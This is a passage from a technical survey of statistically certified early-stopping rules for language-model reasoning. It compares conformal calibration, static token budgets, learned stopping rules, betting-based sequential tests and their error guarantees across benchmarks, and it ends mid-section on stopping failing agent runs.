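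Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If the lower threshold removes half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones, the error rate falls from 10% to 5.8%. If it removes a tenth of the wrong answers and half of the right ones, the rate rises to 16.7%. Wang and colleagues expect the harmful case only when the lower threshold has failed badly, for instance because the questions have changed.

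The two-step selection has a further gap if both steps use the same calibration questions, because the upper threshold then depends on data that the second step treats as fresh. Wang and colleagues argue that the guarantee for the lower threshold holds because they choose it after fixing the upper one, but that order does not remove the dependence. Using separate calibration questions for the second step would solve this, as would testing pairs of thresholds with Learn then Test. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies Learn then Test to a rule with a low-confidence exit and a high-confidence exit. On problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition, this controlled the risk with every confidence signal tested. When the model stated its confidence in words, the signal took only a few distinct values, so the achieved accuracy moved in jumps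 as the target changed. A probe trained alongside the model gave finer control and used fewer tokens at similar accuracy.

### Tests of the two-threshold rule

Wang and colleagues tested their risk control with Qwen3-8B on 1,011 problems from the AIME, a harder competition. They drew 40 random splits, each with 50 calibration questions, and tried risk targets from 0 to 100% in one-point steps. Without the margin, the average test risk stayed near or below the target, but many individual splits exceeded it. The lower threshold did worse because its flexible shape can overfit a small calibration set. With the margin, the test risk stayed below the target for both thresholds.

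The margin's width probably explains much of this success. At a true risk of 10%, the error rate observed on 50 questions typically varies by about four percentage points, and a 17-point margin is about four times that. This is more than enough to make up for the missing correction for the search, but it also means stopping later than necessary. In a further test with calibration sets of 8, 16 and 40 questions, the margin's advantage over the uncorrected rule was greatest for the smallest sets. With 8 questions, though, the margin at δ = 5% is 43 points, so only very loose targets are attainable.

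No single signal was the most efficient at every target, so choosing the signal on the calibration set generally gave a better trade-off between accuracy and tokens than using one signal throughout. With Qwen3-8B on the AIME problems, the algorithm always chose a probe on the hidden states. The probe's advantage may be overstated, because Wang and colleagues trained it on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested it on problems from 1983 to 2025.

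To measure what the lower threshold adds, they pooled AIME problems with GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They labelled each question as solvable or not according to Qwen3-8B's answer at the full budget, then built test sets with three different mixtures:

| Solvable : unsolvable | Upper threshold alone | Effect of adding the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | captures most of the saving | small |
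| 1 : 1 | many chains run to the full budget | clearly fewer tokens at similar accuracy |
| 1 : 3 | many chains run to the full budget | clearly fewer tokens at similar accuracy |

At a typical setting, the upper threshold stopped the reasoning on most solvable questions and the lower threshold stopped it on most unsolvable ones, as intended. For the combined rule, Wang and colleagues fixed the upper threshold at the value with the smallest calibration risk and then varied the lower one. The comparison therefore shows how many tokens adding the lower threshold can save, but doesn't test the guarantee for the two thresholds together.

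Lee and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran the method on 12 combinations of three models and four mathematics benchmarks, again with 40 splits and 50 calibration questions. With the full budget, the models answered about 73% of questions correctly. The table gives the accuracy that the method reached with at most half of the tokens of full reasoning:

| Stopping signal | Upper threshold only | Both thresholds |
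|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the provisional answer | 40.8% | 35.7% |
| Uncertainty about its first token | 54.5% | 44.1% |
| Agreement of successive answers | 53.8% | 41.5% |

The lower threshold reduced accuracy with all three signals. Lee and colleagues were comparing the method with their own competing method, but the result fits the experiment with mixtures. Most of these questions were solvable, so the lower exit had few hopeless chains to stop and could cut off many that would have reached the right answer. An operator who doesn't know what share of incoming questions the model can solve should compare the rule with and without the lower exit on the calibration set before deploying it.

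## How much computation a certified rule saves

Papers on early stopping usually report savings relative to full reasoning. A simpler alternative is to cut every chain at the same number of tokens and ask for an answer there. This *static budget* needs no training and interrupts the reasoning at most once per question. It can be certified with the same statistical test as any other rule, so a more elaborate rule is worth using only if it saves more than a static budget certified to the same risk. Many papers leave this comparison out. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector for repetitive reasoning steps and reports an average saving of 26.2% with accuracy preserved. Its main comparisons are with other adaptive rules and with prompts that ask for brevity, not with a static budget.

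Dong and colleagues compared a static budget with a learned stopping rule on 15 combinations of model and task. On average, the static budget saved 20.5% of generated tokens and the learned rule saved 22.7%. A single fixed limit therefore provides most of the learned rule's apparent benefit on average, although each method saved much more than the other on some combinations.

### Lost questions and accuracy

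Dong and colleagues count a question as *lost* when full reasoning gets it right and the stopping rule doesn't. The *lost-correct risk* R is the share of all questions lost. Let F = 1 when full reasoning is right and C = 1 when the rule's answer is right. Then

- accuracy of full reasoning = P(F = 1, C = 1) + P(F = 1, C = 0);
- accuracy of the rule = P(F = 1, C = 1) + P(F = 0, C = 1).

The term P(F = 1, C = 0) is R, so subtracting gives

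fall in accuracy = R − P(F = 0, C = 1) ≤ R.

A rule with a risk of at most 5% lowers accuracy by at most five percentage points. The drop is usually smaller, because stopping early sometimes keeps a right answer that the model would later have changed to a wrong one. On GSM8K with Qwen3-8B, the learned rule changed the answer from right to wrong on 3.6% of questions, but accuracy fell by only 2.8 points, from 96.0% to 93.2%.

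This risk also changes what a learned rule should predict. Stopping on a wrong provisional answer loses nothing if full reasoning would also get the question wrong. Dong and colleagues therefore train their rule to predict whether stopping is *safe*, meaning that the provisional answer is right or full reasoning is wrong, instead of just whether the provisional answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions across academic subjects, a rule trained on the correctness label saved 11.3 to 22.6 points less than the static budget, while one trained on the safe-to-stop label saved 4.4 to 14.3 points less. The correctness label still saved more in three of the 15 combinations.

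The rule is a logistic regression. The language model gives a provisional answer at up to 14 checkpoints between 0 and 12,288 tokens, and generation stops when the regression's predicted probability of safety passes a threshold. The regression's inputs are the number of tokens so far, the model's confidence in the provisional answer, the agreement among successive answers, and the frequency of words such as "wait".

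### The price of asking for an answer

Each provisional answer costs a few generated tokens. It may also require sending the model the question and all the reasoning so far, and then sending them again to resume the reasoning. Suppose the prompt has P tokens, the rule asks at B₀, B₁, …, B_j tokens and stops at B_j, and the k-th provisional answer has ℓ_k tokens. If a re-sent token costs r times as much as a generated one, the total cost is

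B_j + Σ_{k≤j} ℓ_k + r [ Σ_{k≤j} (P + B_k) + Σ_{k<j} (P + B_k) ].

The first sum in the brackets covers the requests for an answer, and the second covers the resumptions. With a static budget that cuts a chain at B tokens, there is one request and no resumption, so the total is B + ℓ + r(P + B).

The problem about Allen's age shows how much r matters. Full reasoning took 1,060 tokens plus 5 for the answer. Suppose the prompt has 50 tokens, and compare a rule that asks at every checkpoint and stops at 768 tokens with a static budget of 512:

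| Price of a re-sent token (r) | Rule that stops at 768 | Static budget of 512 | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 796 | 517 | 1,065 |
| 0.025 | 893 | 531 | 1,065 |
| 0.25 | 1,766 | 658 | 1,065 |

At the highest price, the rule costs two-thirds more than letting the model finish. An operator who runs the model can have r = 0, because the server can keep the processed text in memory and branch from it. Dong and colleagues use 0.025 for a service that discounts recently processed text and 0.25 for one that doesn't. These values are realistic. On OpenAI's price list for GPT-6 Astra, an ordinary input token costs 0.2 times as much as an output token, and a cached one costs 0.02 times as much. OpenAI also charges 0.25 times the output price for each token written to the cache, which the formula leaves out.

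### Where each family saves more

Two of the four models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. The other two were versions of Qwen 7B and Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. The five tasks were GSM8K, MATH-500 (500 problems from MATH), AQuA (multiple-choice word problems in mathematics), GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. Dong and colleagues trained the learned rule on separate questions, usually 500 per task, and certified both families with the exact binomial test and fixed-sequence testing at α = δ = 5%. The results for Qwen3, averaged over the 50 random splits, with r = 0, were:

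| Task | Model | Static budget saves | Learned rule saves | Difference (points) | Full reasoning wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-8B | 34.1% | 45.7% | +11.7 | 4% |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 50.6% | +17.0 | 3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B | 13.7% | 25.2% | +11.5 | 8% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-32B | 18.3% | 28.7% | +10.4 | 6% |
| AQuA | Qwen3-8B | 18.7% | 29.1% | +10.4 | 10% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-8B | 4.0% | 11.0% | +7.0 | 38% |
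| GPQA-Diamond | Qwen3-32B | 4.7% | 19.2% | +14.6 | 37% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-8B | 31.1% | 26.0% | −5.2 | 24% |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-32B | 33.4% | 19.2% | −14.3 | 18% |

The static budget led by 1.3 to 8.2 points in all six combinations with the other two models, so the result depends on the model as well as the task. On GSM8K, those two models reasoned for fewer than 200 tokens and worked out the solution in their final response instead. When Dong and colleagues used that response as the full-reasoning answer, the learned rule led on GSM8K with both models.

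The static budget does well on MMLU-Pro partly because it shortens every chain that exceeds its limit, including those for questions the model would get wrong anyway. Stopping early on those questions can't lose a correct answer. With full reasoning, the four models got 18% to 41% of MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and those questions contributed 12.3 to 19.8 points of the static budget's saving but only 8.0 to 16.2 points of the learned rule's. The upper threshold of Wang and colleagues had the same weakness as the learned rule on unsolvable questions.

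GPQA-Diamond has even more wrong answers with Qwen3, yet the static budget saves almost no computation on it. Dong and colleagues think this is probably because the model settles on some right answers late. For one in ten of the questions answered correctly with full reasoning, the provisional answer becomes permanently correct only after 5,835 tokens with Qwen3-32B and 7,524 with Qwen3-8B. On MMLU-Pro the figures are 2,048 and 3,072. About 62% of GPQA-Diamond answers are right, so these questions make up about 6% of the total, and a much shorter limit could lose more than the permitted 5%. A learned rule can allow more tokens for these questions and still stop others early. The small calibration set further limits the static budget's savings, because the test allows a loss rate of only 1% on 99 questions, compared with 3.2% on the 500 used for MMLU-Pro.

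On mathematics with Qwen3, the learned rule needed several signals to beat the static budget. With its best single group of inputs, it saved 22.2% on average, compared with 24.9% for the static budget. Dong and colleagues also certified four single-signal rules together, which saved less than the static budget in 13 of the 15 combinations. A signal that sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer needs a very cautious threshold to meet a 5% target, so a rule that uses it rarely stops early.

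The large differences are more reliable than the small ones. Dong and colleagues generated new chains twice for two of the combinations. The learned rule's lead stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but the difference ranged from −5.2 to +3.4 points on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B.

Other comparisons with fixed limits also gave mixed results, though none used a certified limit. *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that predicted budgets beat equal ones at averages of 16 to 96 tokens per question and did worse above that. *TRACES* (2026), which stops when the model moves from building an answer to checking it, reports being only competitive with a token-count rule at equal token use. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), a trained probe consistently beat cutting each chain at a fixed percentage of its length.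 That baseline is weaker than a static budget because it shortens short chains as well as long ones, and using it requires knowing each chain's length in advance.

### How the risk target and the price change the ranking

In eight of the 15 combinations, the better family changed at least once as the risk target rose from 5% to 20%. The table gives the learned rule's lead over the static budget, in percentage points, for four combinations:

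| Task and model | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 15% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | +17.0 | +18.3 | +20.5 | +13.2 |
| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | +10.4 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | +14.6 | +9.5 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | −14.3 | −3.9 | −4.4 | +2.0 |

On GPQA-Diamond, a looser target raises the static budget's saving from 4.7% to 55.0%, because the budget can then end before the answers to late-settling questions have stabilized. Looser targets also reduce accuracy. At a 15% target, the learned rule saved 68.9% of tokens on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B, but accuracy fell from 96.8% to 85.1%.

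The price of re-sent text affects the learned rule more because it checks so often. On mathematics with Qwen3, its lead disappeared at values of r between 0.026 and 0.079. OpenAI's cached price is just below that range, and its ordinary input price is well above it. Checking less often helps when re-sending is expensive. With four checkpoints instead of 14, the learned rule kept its lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B up to r = 0.34. But fewer checkpoints also mean fewer chances to stop, and with only two, the saving at r = 0 fell from 50.6% to 23.7%.

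### Letting the calibration data choose

Instead of choosing between the static budget and the learned rule in advance, an operator can certify both families, each at δ/2, and deploy whichever certified setting uses the least computation on the calibration questions. At r = 0, this saved 23.7% of computation on average, slightly more than using either family everywhere. Using the static budget everywhere saved up to 17.0 percentage points less than the better family, and using the learned rule everywhere saved up to 14.3 points less. At r = 0.025, the learned rule's largest shortfall was 27.4 points.

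The combined procedure fell 2.3 points short on average at r = 0, because each family must pass a stricter test and the choice is based on a finite sample. Its worst shortfall was 11.6 points, on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-32B, where the test allowed no calibration losses after δ was split. In the other combinations, the shortfall was at most 4.0 points at any of the three prices.

The learned rule also needs training data. In the seven combinations where it led, it had to handle 2,170 to 5,210 requests before it saved as many tokens as were used to generate the full training set. With 50 training questions, this took 330 to 1,480 requests, but the rule's lead shrank by more than half in four of the seven combinations. These figures exclude the cost of finding the correct answers, which could be larger than the cost of generating the training set if people have to write them.

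Dong and colleagues work through a service that runs Qwen3-32B on questions like those in GSM8K, with a 5% risk target. Here the procedure also chooses among four checkpoint schedules for the learned rule:

| Serving arrangement | Static budget | Learned rule, 14 checkpoints | Chosen on calibration data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server, r = 0 | 33.6% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Discounted re-sent text, r = 0.025 | 32.6% | 44.5% | 43.4% |
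| No discount, r = 0.25 | 23.6% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

Full reasoning takes about 940 tokens per request. On its own server, the service would save about 460 million tokens per million requests with the chosen rule and 315 million with the static budget. The chosen rule would lower accuracy from 96.8% to 94.3%, adding about 25,000 wrong answers. The service would save roughly 18,000 tokens for each additional wrong answer, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. For a service with questions like those in MMLU-Pro, the same procedure saves 31.2% on its own server, about two points less than the static budget alone.

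### Response times

Interruptions could offset the time saved by generating fewer tokens, so Dong and colleagues measured response times with Qwen3-8B on one H100 GPU that handled 16 requests at once. They served 167 questions per task under each rule. Mean response time fell almost exactly in proportion to the number of generated tokens. On MATH-500, the learned rule took 80% of the time of full reasoning and the static budget took 93%. On MMLU-Pro, they took 65% and 60%.

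The two families speed up different requests. On MMLU-Pro, the static budget cut the 90th percentile of response time from 139 seconds with full reasoning to 48, but barely changed the median, which went from 31 seconds to 32. The learned rule cut the median to 21 seconds and the 90th percentile to 63.

Published results conflict on whether another rule, DEER, saves time. DEER stops when the model's confidence in a provisional answer passes a threshold. Its developers measured response times 28% to 40% shorter than full reasoning, while Min and colleagues found it slower and blamed the repeated requests for answers. Reprocessing the reasoning at each request is unlikely to explain all of the slowdown. When Dong and colleagues forced the server to do this by turning off the cache, the learned rule's time per generated token was only 4% above that of full reasoning on MATH-500. The number of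 generated tokens may explain more. In one of Min and colleagues' tests, on GPQA-Diamond with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, DEER generated about four times as many tokens as full reasoning, including its provisional answers.

### Training the model to reason less

An operator can also retrain the model instead of interrupting it. *AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to teach models to skip reasoning on easy questions. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and skipping the reasoning earns a bonus of 0.05. Training therefore favours skipping only when doing so lowers the chance of a correct answer by less than five percentage points. The original model never skips reasoning, so *AdaptThink* forced half of the training samples to start without it. Training the 7-billion-parameter version on 40,000 mathematics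 problems took 28 hours on 32 H800 GPUs.

The bonus sets a trade-off during training, but nothing tests the finished model's risk on the questions it will serve. Dong and colleagues compared the released 7B model with certified rules on the model it was trained from, this time using each model's own final response as the full-reasoning answer:

| Task | AdaptThink saves | AdaptThink loses | Best certified rule saves | Accuracy: original, AdaptThink, certified |
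|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.4% | 4.5% | 19.6% (learned) | 89.0%, 90.4%, 86.0% |
| MATH-500 | 56.3% | 3.4% | 24.9% (static) | 89.0%, 89.9%, 86.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6% | 9.5% | 28.5% (static) | 57.7%, 56.7%, 55.9% |

On mathematics, AdaptThink saves roughly twice as much and is more accurate. Its loss rates there are below 5%, but it would usually fail certification on both GSM8K and MATH-500. The exact test would allow a loss rate of only about 3.5% on GSM8K, with a calibration half of 660 questions, and 2.4% on MATH-500, with 250.

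On MMLU-Pro, AdaptThink got 9.5% of questions wrong that the original model had answered correctly, but its accuracy fell by only one point, so it must have corrected the original model's answers on about 8.5%. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because AdaptThink writes a new reasoning chain, whereas a stopping rule cuts the original one short. An operator who cares only about average accuracy might prefer AdaptThink, since the certified static budget was slightly less accurate. Lost-correct risk matters more to an operator who wants to preserve answers that were already right.

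*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also finds that, with little loss of accuracy, training can shorten reasoning much further than cutting it off can. Cutting off a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model at 2,048 tokens lowered its average accuracy from 62.4% to 31.9%, while versions trained to be brief scored 61.0% and 62.3% at about the same average length. A 30-point fall in accuracy means a lost-correct risk of at least 30%, so a limit that short would almost certainly fail a test at any of the risk targets above.

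*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) trains a model to answer within a hard token limit, then uses conformal risk control to decide which of its answers to submit. This bounds the rate of wrong submitted answers, averaged over calibration sets, but it doesn't limit how many of the original model's right answers are lost.

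## Tests that can be checked after every sample or step

The stopping rules described so far get their thresholds from a calibration set before the model sees any new question. A user can also gather evidence while the model works on a question and stop as soon as there is enough. An ordinary statistical test is not valid when used this way, because each extra check adds another chance of a false alarm.

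Suppose a model gives answer A to a question exactly half the time, and the user wants to know whether A has a majority. An exact binomial test at the 5% level, run once after 20 samples, gives a false positive 2.1% of the time. If the user runs the test after every sample and stops at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive within 20 samples is 9.9%. With no limit on the number of samples, a false positive is eventually certain.

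Calibration accounts for repeated checking across a population of questions because it evaluates the stopping rule as a whole. A rule may check its signal at fifty steps, but on each calibration question it stops once and returns one answer, which has one loss. The measured loss rate therefore includes any errors caused by repeated checking. But a user who wants to draw a conclusion about a single question from its own samples has no other questions to average over, and so needs a test that stays valid however often they check.

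### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

Such a test can use an *e-process*, which *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains through betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis before each sample. The gambler can't borrow, so their wealth never falls below zero, and the odds are set so that no bet makes money on average if the null hypothesis is true. A large gain is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

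In the example, the null hypothesis is that the probability θ of A is at most 1/2. Suppose the gambler always bets half of their current wealth on A at even odds. Their wealth is multiplied by 1.5 when A appears and by 0.5 otherwise. The expected multiplier is 1.5θ + 0.5(1 − θ) = 0.5 + θ, which is at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939, limits how often such a gambler gets rich by luck. If M_t is the wealth after t bets and the null hypothesis is true, then

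P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler quits when their wealth first reaches 1/α or after T bets, whichever comes first. Choosing when to quit can't make a losing game profitable, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. Final wealth is at least 1/α if the gambler reaches 1/α, and it is never negative. The expected final wealth is therefore at least 1/α times the probability of reaching 1/α, so that probability is at most α. This holds for every T, so it also holds without a time limit.

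With α = 5% the boundary is 20. Here is one possible run:

| Sample | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Wealth | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.13 | 1.69 | 2.53 | 3.80 | 5.70 | 8.54 | 12.81 | 19.22 | 28.83 |

The user can stop after the eleventh sample and report that A has a majority, even though they checked after every sample. Without the one B answer, eight samples would have been enough.

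The size of the stake affects only the speed of the test, provided the gambler sets it before seeing the next sample. If A's true probability is 60%, staking half is too bold and wealth shrinks in the long run. The best stake is then a fifth. Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, show that with stakes that approach the best one, the test needs roughly

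ln(1/α) / [θ ln(2θ) + (1 − θ) ln(2(1 − θ))]

samples. At α = 5% this is about 8 samples if A's probability is 90%, 150 if it is 60%, and 600 if it is 55%.

### Certifying the model's most frequent answer

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses bets of this kind to certify that a particular answer is the one the model gives most often. The user names the target answer before sampling starts. The null hypothesis is that some other answer is at least as likely.

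Against a rival answer a, the gambler wins when the target r appears and loses when the rival does, so after N(r) and N(a) appearances the wealth is

(1 + λ)^N(r) × (1 − λ)^N(a),

where λ is the share of wealth staked. CITE averages this over several values of λ, because the best one depends on unknown probabilities. It then checks only the most frequent rival so far, against which the wealth is lowest. Having many rivals doesn't require a correction. If the null hypothesis is true, some particular rival is at least as likely as the target, and a false certification requires the gambler to get rich against that one.

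The dangerous rival might not have appeared yet, though. An answer with probability u is still missing after t samples with probability (1 − u)^t. As an upper bound on the probability of any unseen answer, CITE takes the smallest u for which

(1 − u)^t ≤ uα/3.

With α = 5%, the bound is 24% after 20 samples, 12% after 50 and 6.6% after 100. The factor u divides the allowed chance of error among the possible answers in proportion to their probabilities. These probabilities add up to one, so the total chance of error is at most α/3 however many answers the model could give.

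CITE also uses betting to compute a lower bound on the target's probability. It certifies the target once the wealth against the leading rival reaches 3/α and the target's lower bound exceeds the bound for unseen answers. The test against the rival, the target's lower bound and the bound for unseen answers each fail with probability at most α/3, so CITE falsely certifies the target with probability at most α.

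Ota and colleagues tested CITE at the 5% level with two open models, Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20b, on mathematics, science and emergency-room questions. To measure false certifications, they named the second most frequent answer as the target. Across all methods and sample budgets, the false certification rate reached 5.2% on one of the six combinations of model and dataset and was at most 1.2% on the other five. With the most frequent answer as the target, CITE certified at least 98% of the emergency-room cases with Qwen3-30B, after about 12 samples on average.

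The most frequent answer may still be wrong. If a model makes the same mistake on 90% of its attempts, CITE will quickly and correctly certify that mistake as the model's most frequent answer.

Singh and Chowdhury's method, E-RWSC, doesn't need a target chosen in advance. It opens a new betting account for each answer when it first appears and gives the j-th answer a share 1/(j(j + 1)) of the error budget. The shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to one. With α = 10%, the accounts for the first three answers have boundaries of 20, 60 and 120. An answer whose account reaches its boundary has a certified probability above 50%, which is a stricter condition than being the most frequent. A reward model, which scores the quality of answers, helps set the stakes. Poor scores slow the test but don't make it invalid.

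They ran both methods on MATH-500 with the small model Qwen2.5-3B and up to 512 samples per question:

| Method | Questions certified | Certified answers that were correct | Average samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CITE | 85.8% | 83.7% | 125 |
| E-RWSC | 65.2% | 94.5% | 196 |

At most 0.4% of E-RWSC's certifications were false, meaning that the answer lacked a majority, but 5.5% of the certified answers were wrong. E-RWSC's higher accuracy probably comes largely from its stricter condition, which leaves more of the hard questions uncertified.

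The certificate also requires more samples. With a cap of 24 samples, CITE used 21.7 on average and E-RWSC used 15.6. ConSol, an earlier stopping rule without a comparable guarantee, used 8.0. All three reached about 75% accuracy.

These tests assume that the samples are independent draws from the model's answers to the question. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) examines samples that all continue from the same randomly drawn opening of the reasoning. The test then certifies that an answer has a majority among continuations of that opening, but the answer may not have a majority over all openings. Certificates for single questions likewise don't establish that a model is consistent across a whole task. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on AIME problems, the test certified a majority on 24% of the problems, but the leading answer's probability averaged about 42%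 over all problems. A valid test of that average uses one bet per problem instead of one per sample, and it certified nothing in this case.

### Betting on a single chain of reasoning

An e-process can be used on the steps of a single chain, even though they depend on each other, because it requires only that the next bet has no positive expected gain under the null hypothesis, given everything so far. Lee and colleagues use this property in CES (Calibration-Free Early Stopping), which needs no calibration questions.

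CES asks for a provisional answer after each step and computes a stopping signal s_t. In the main version the signal is the number of latest answers in a row that agree, up to eight, divided by eight and smoothed. Two gamblers bet on the same signal. The *commit stream* bets that the signal is above its own slow-moving trend, and the *abstain stream* bets that it is falling. Their gains at each step, called increments, are

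- commit: s_t − e_t, where the trend is e_t = 0.05 s_t + 0.95 e_(t−1);
- abstain: 1 if the signal fell, −1 if it rose, and 0 if it didn't change.

Each stream multiplies its wealth by one plus the stake times the increment. The stake depends on the stream's past increments and is at most 1/2. If the commit stream's wealth reaches 1/α first, the model returns its provisional answer. If the abstain stream's wealth does, the question goes to a fallback, such as another system. If neither reaches 1/α, the model finishes its reasoning.

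Suppose the signal has long been steady at 0.2, then jumps to 0.8 and stays there. The commit increments start at 0.57 and shrink by 5% per step as the trend catches up. The stream reaches its boundary of 10 at the fourteenth step after the jump with α = 10%, but takes about fifty steps with α = 1%. The abstain stream reacts faster and, starting afresh, needs seven falls in a row at α = 10%.

A signal that levels off early therefore provides little evidence. When Lee and colleagues used the model's confidence as the signal, the commit stream alone could not reduce token use below 70% of full reasoning at any α they tried.

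They compared CES with Conformal Thinking on the same 12 combinations of model and benchmark, over which adding a lower threshold had reduced Conformal Thinking's average accuracy. The table gives average accuracy within a limit on token use. CES uses the agreement signal, and Conformal Thinking uses whichever of three signals did best at that limit.

| Tokens used, relative to full reasoning | CES, both exits | Conformal Thinking, both exits | CES, commit only | Conformal Thinking, upper exit only |
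|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 30% | 44.1% | 35.2% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| At most 50% | 57.4% | 44.1% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| At most 70% | 65.6% | 48.6% | 63.7% | 63.1% |
| At most 90% | 69.0% | 64.5% | 69.0% | 68.3% |

CES clearly beats only the two-exit version of Conformal Thinking. It leads the single-exit version by at most about two points. But CES doesn't need questions with known answers, which is an advantage for an operator who has none.

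Both methods are much less accurate at these limits than full reasoning, which gets 72.6% of the questions right. This is partly because asking for provisional answers so often adds 45% to 85% to the token count over a whole chain. The table includes these extra tokens.

CES also did better than Conformal Thinking when the task changed. Lee and colleagues took thresholds that Conformal Thinking had calibrated on one combination and applied them to another, for all 132 ordered pairs. At the same token use, the transferred thresholds gave much lower accuracy than thresholds calibrated on the right combination. CES used the same values of α for every combination and outperformed the transferred thresholds over the whole range of token use.

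### What the bound in CES covers

The same α does not give the same error rate on every task. CES's null hypothesis is that the agreement signal doesn't tend to rise above its trend, and Ville's inequality limits how often the commit stream fires when this is true. This bound doesn't limit how often the chosen answer is wrong. If a model settles on a wrong answer, the signal does rise, so the bound doesn't count stopping there as a false alarm.

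Lee and colleagues measured how often CES stopped on a wrong answer when full reasoning would have given the right one, which is the lost-correct risk that Dong and colleagues control. At α = 10%, this happened on an average of 25.6% of all questions, with a range of 16.0% to 40.8% across the 12 combinations. At α = 1%, the average was 13.5%.

The null hypothesis also often fails to hold, because the slow trend lags behind a rising signal. Lee and colleagues give a weaker bound for this case, α × c, where c is a limit on the commit stream's expected wealth at the end of the chain. Their estimates of c range from 158 to 1,118. Even at α = 1%, the bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

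An operator who needs an error rate should therefore treat α as a setting to calibrate. Lee and colleagues recommend adding a calibration step when there is a strict risk target. For example, the operator could choose several candidate values of α and certify one with Learn then Test. This requires calibration data, which would otherwise not be needed, and strict targets may still be out of reach. At α = 1%, four of the 12 combinations had a lost-correct risk below 10%, and none had a risk below 5%.

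If a program can check each sampled answer for errors, a user can test the error rate on a single question directly. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps sampling until a confidence interval for that rate, valid at every sample size at once, lies entirely on one side of the target. Even if the checker finds no errors, the formula needs 296 samples to certify a rate below 10% with a 5% chance of failure. A test based on betting can need fewer. A gambler who stakes half of their current wealth on each answer being free of errors, at odds that are fair for a 10% error rate, would reach the wealth needed for the same guarantee after 56 error-free samples.

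### Dividing an error budget across turns

Some systems work in turns, searching for documents, reasoning about them and deciding whether to search again. In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) calibrate such systems with a method called MiCP. After each turn, the model draws 15 answers, and MiCP groups those with the same meaning. If the answers agree closely enough, the system stops and returns every group that passes a second threshold. For questions that reach the last turn, the returned set also includes the label "Can't Answer", which counts as correct if none of the sampled answers was right.

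Stopping early is a mistake if no right answer has appeared yet, because the set then contains neither a right answer nor the label. This can happen at any turn, so MiCP gives each turn t its own error limit α_t. By the union bound, the chance of a mistake at some turn is at most the sum of the chances at each turn. Let w_t be the share of questions still running at turn t that have no right answer so far, and let w be the share of all questions that never get one. MiCP requires

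w₀α₀ + w₁α₁ + … ≤ wα.

Suppose α = 10% and w = 40%, so the early stops may account for up to 4 percentage points of error. If w₀ = 60% and α₀ = 2%, the first turn uses 1.2 points. If w₁ = 50% and α₁ = 3%, the second turn uses 1.5 points, which leaves 1.3 for later turns. The second threshold may lose the right answer on a fraction α of the remaining questions, so the total error is at most wα + (1 − w)α = α.

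Like other split conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over calibration sets. MiCP also sets both thresholds on the same questions, although the second threshold depends on where the first makes the system stop. A strict proof would need separate questions for each threshold.

The budget can be split among turns in any way, and MiCP uses a separate set of questions to search for a good split. Assigning more of the budget to early turns makes the system stop sooner. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on five question-answering datasets with three models, using 300 questions for calibration and 300 for testing. Coverage was at or above the target in nearly every case. The system used an average of 2.6 of the three available turns with their main search criterion, and 2.4 when the search minimised only the number of turns.

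Some of the sets were too large to be useful. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the average set from Qwen3.5-9B had 43 answers, drawn from at most 45 samples. On TriviaQA, the sets from GPT-4o-mini had about two answers.

### Stopping an agent that is going to fail

An agent, a model that acts through tools or a series of steps, can keep running long after it has gone wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier's score for each step to stop such runs early. Its null hypothesis is that the run will succeed, so a false alarm means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

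Accurate probabilities from a verifier are not enough to control false alarms. In an example from the paper, a verifier accurately gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. About 1% of runs succeed, and about half of those are in the low-scoring group. A rule that rejects runs scored below 1% would stop about half of all successful runs.

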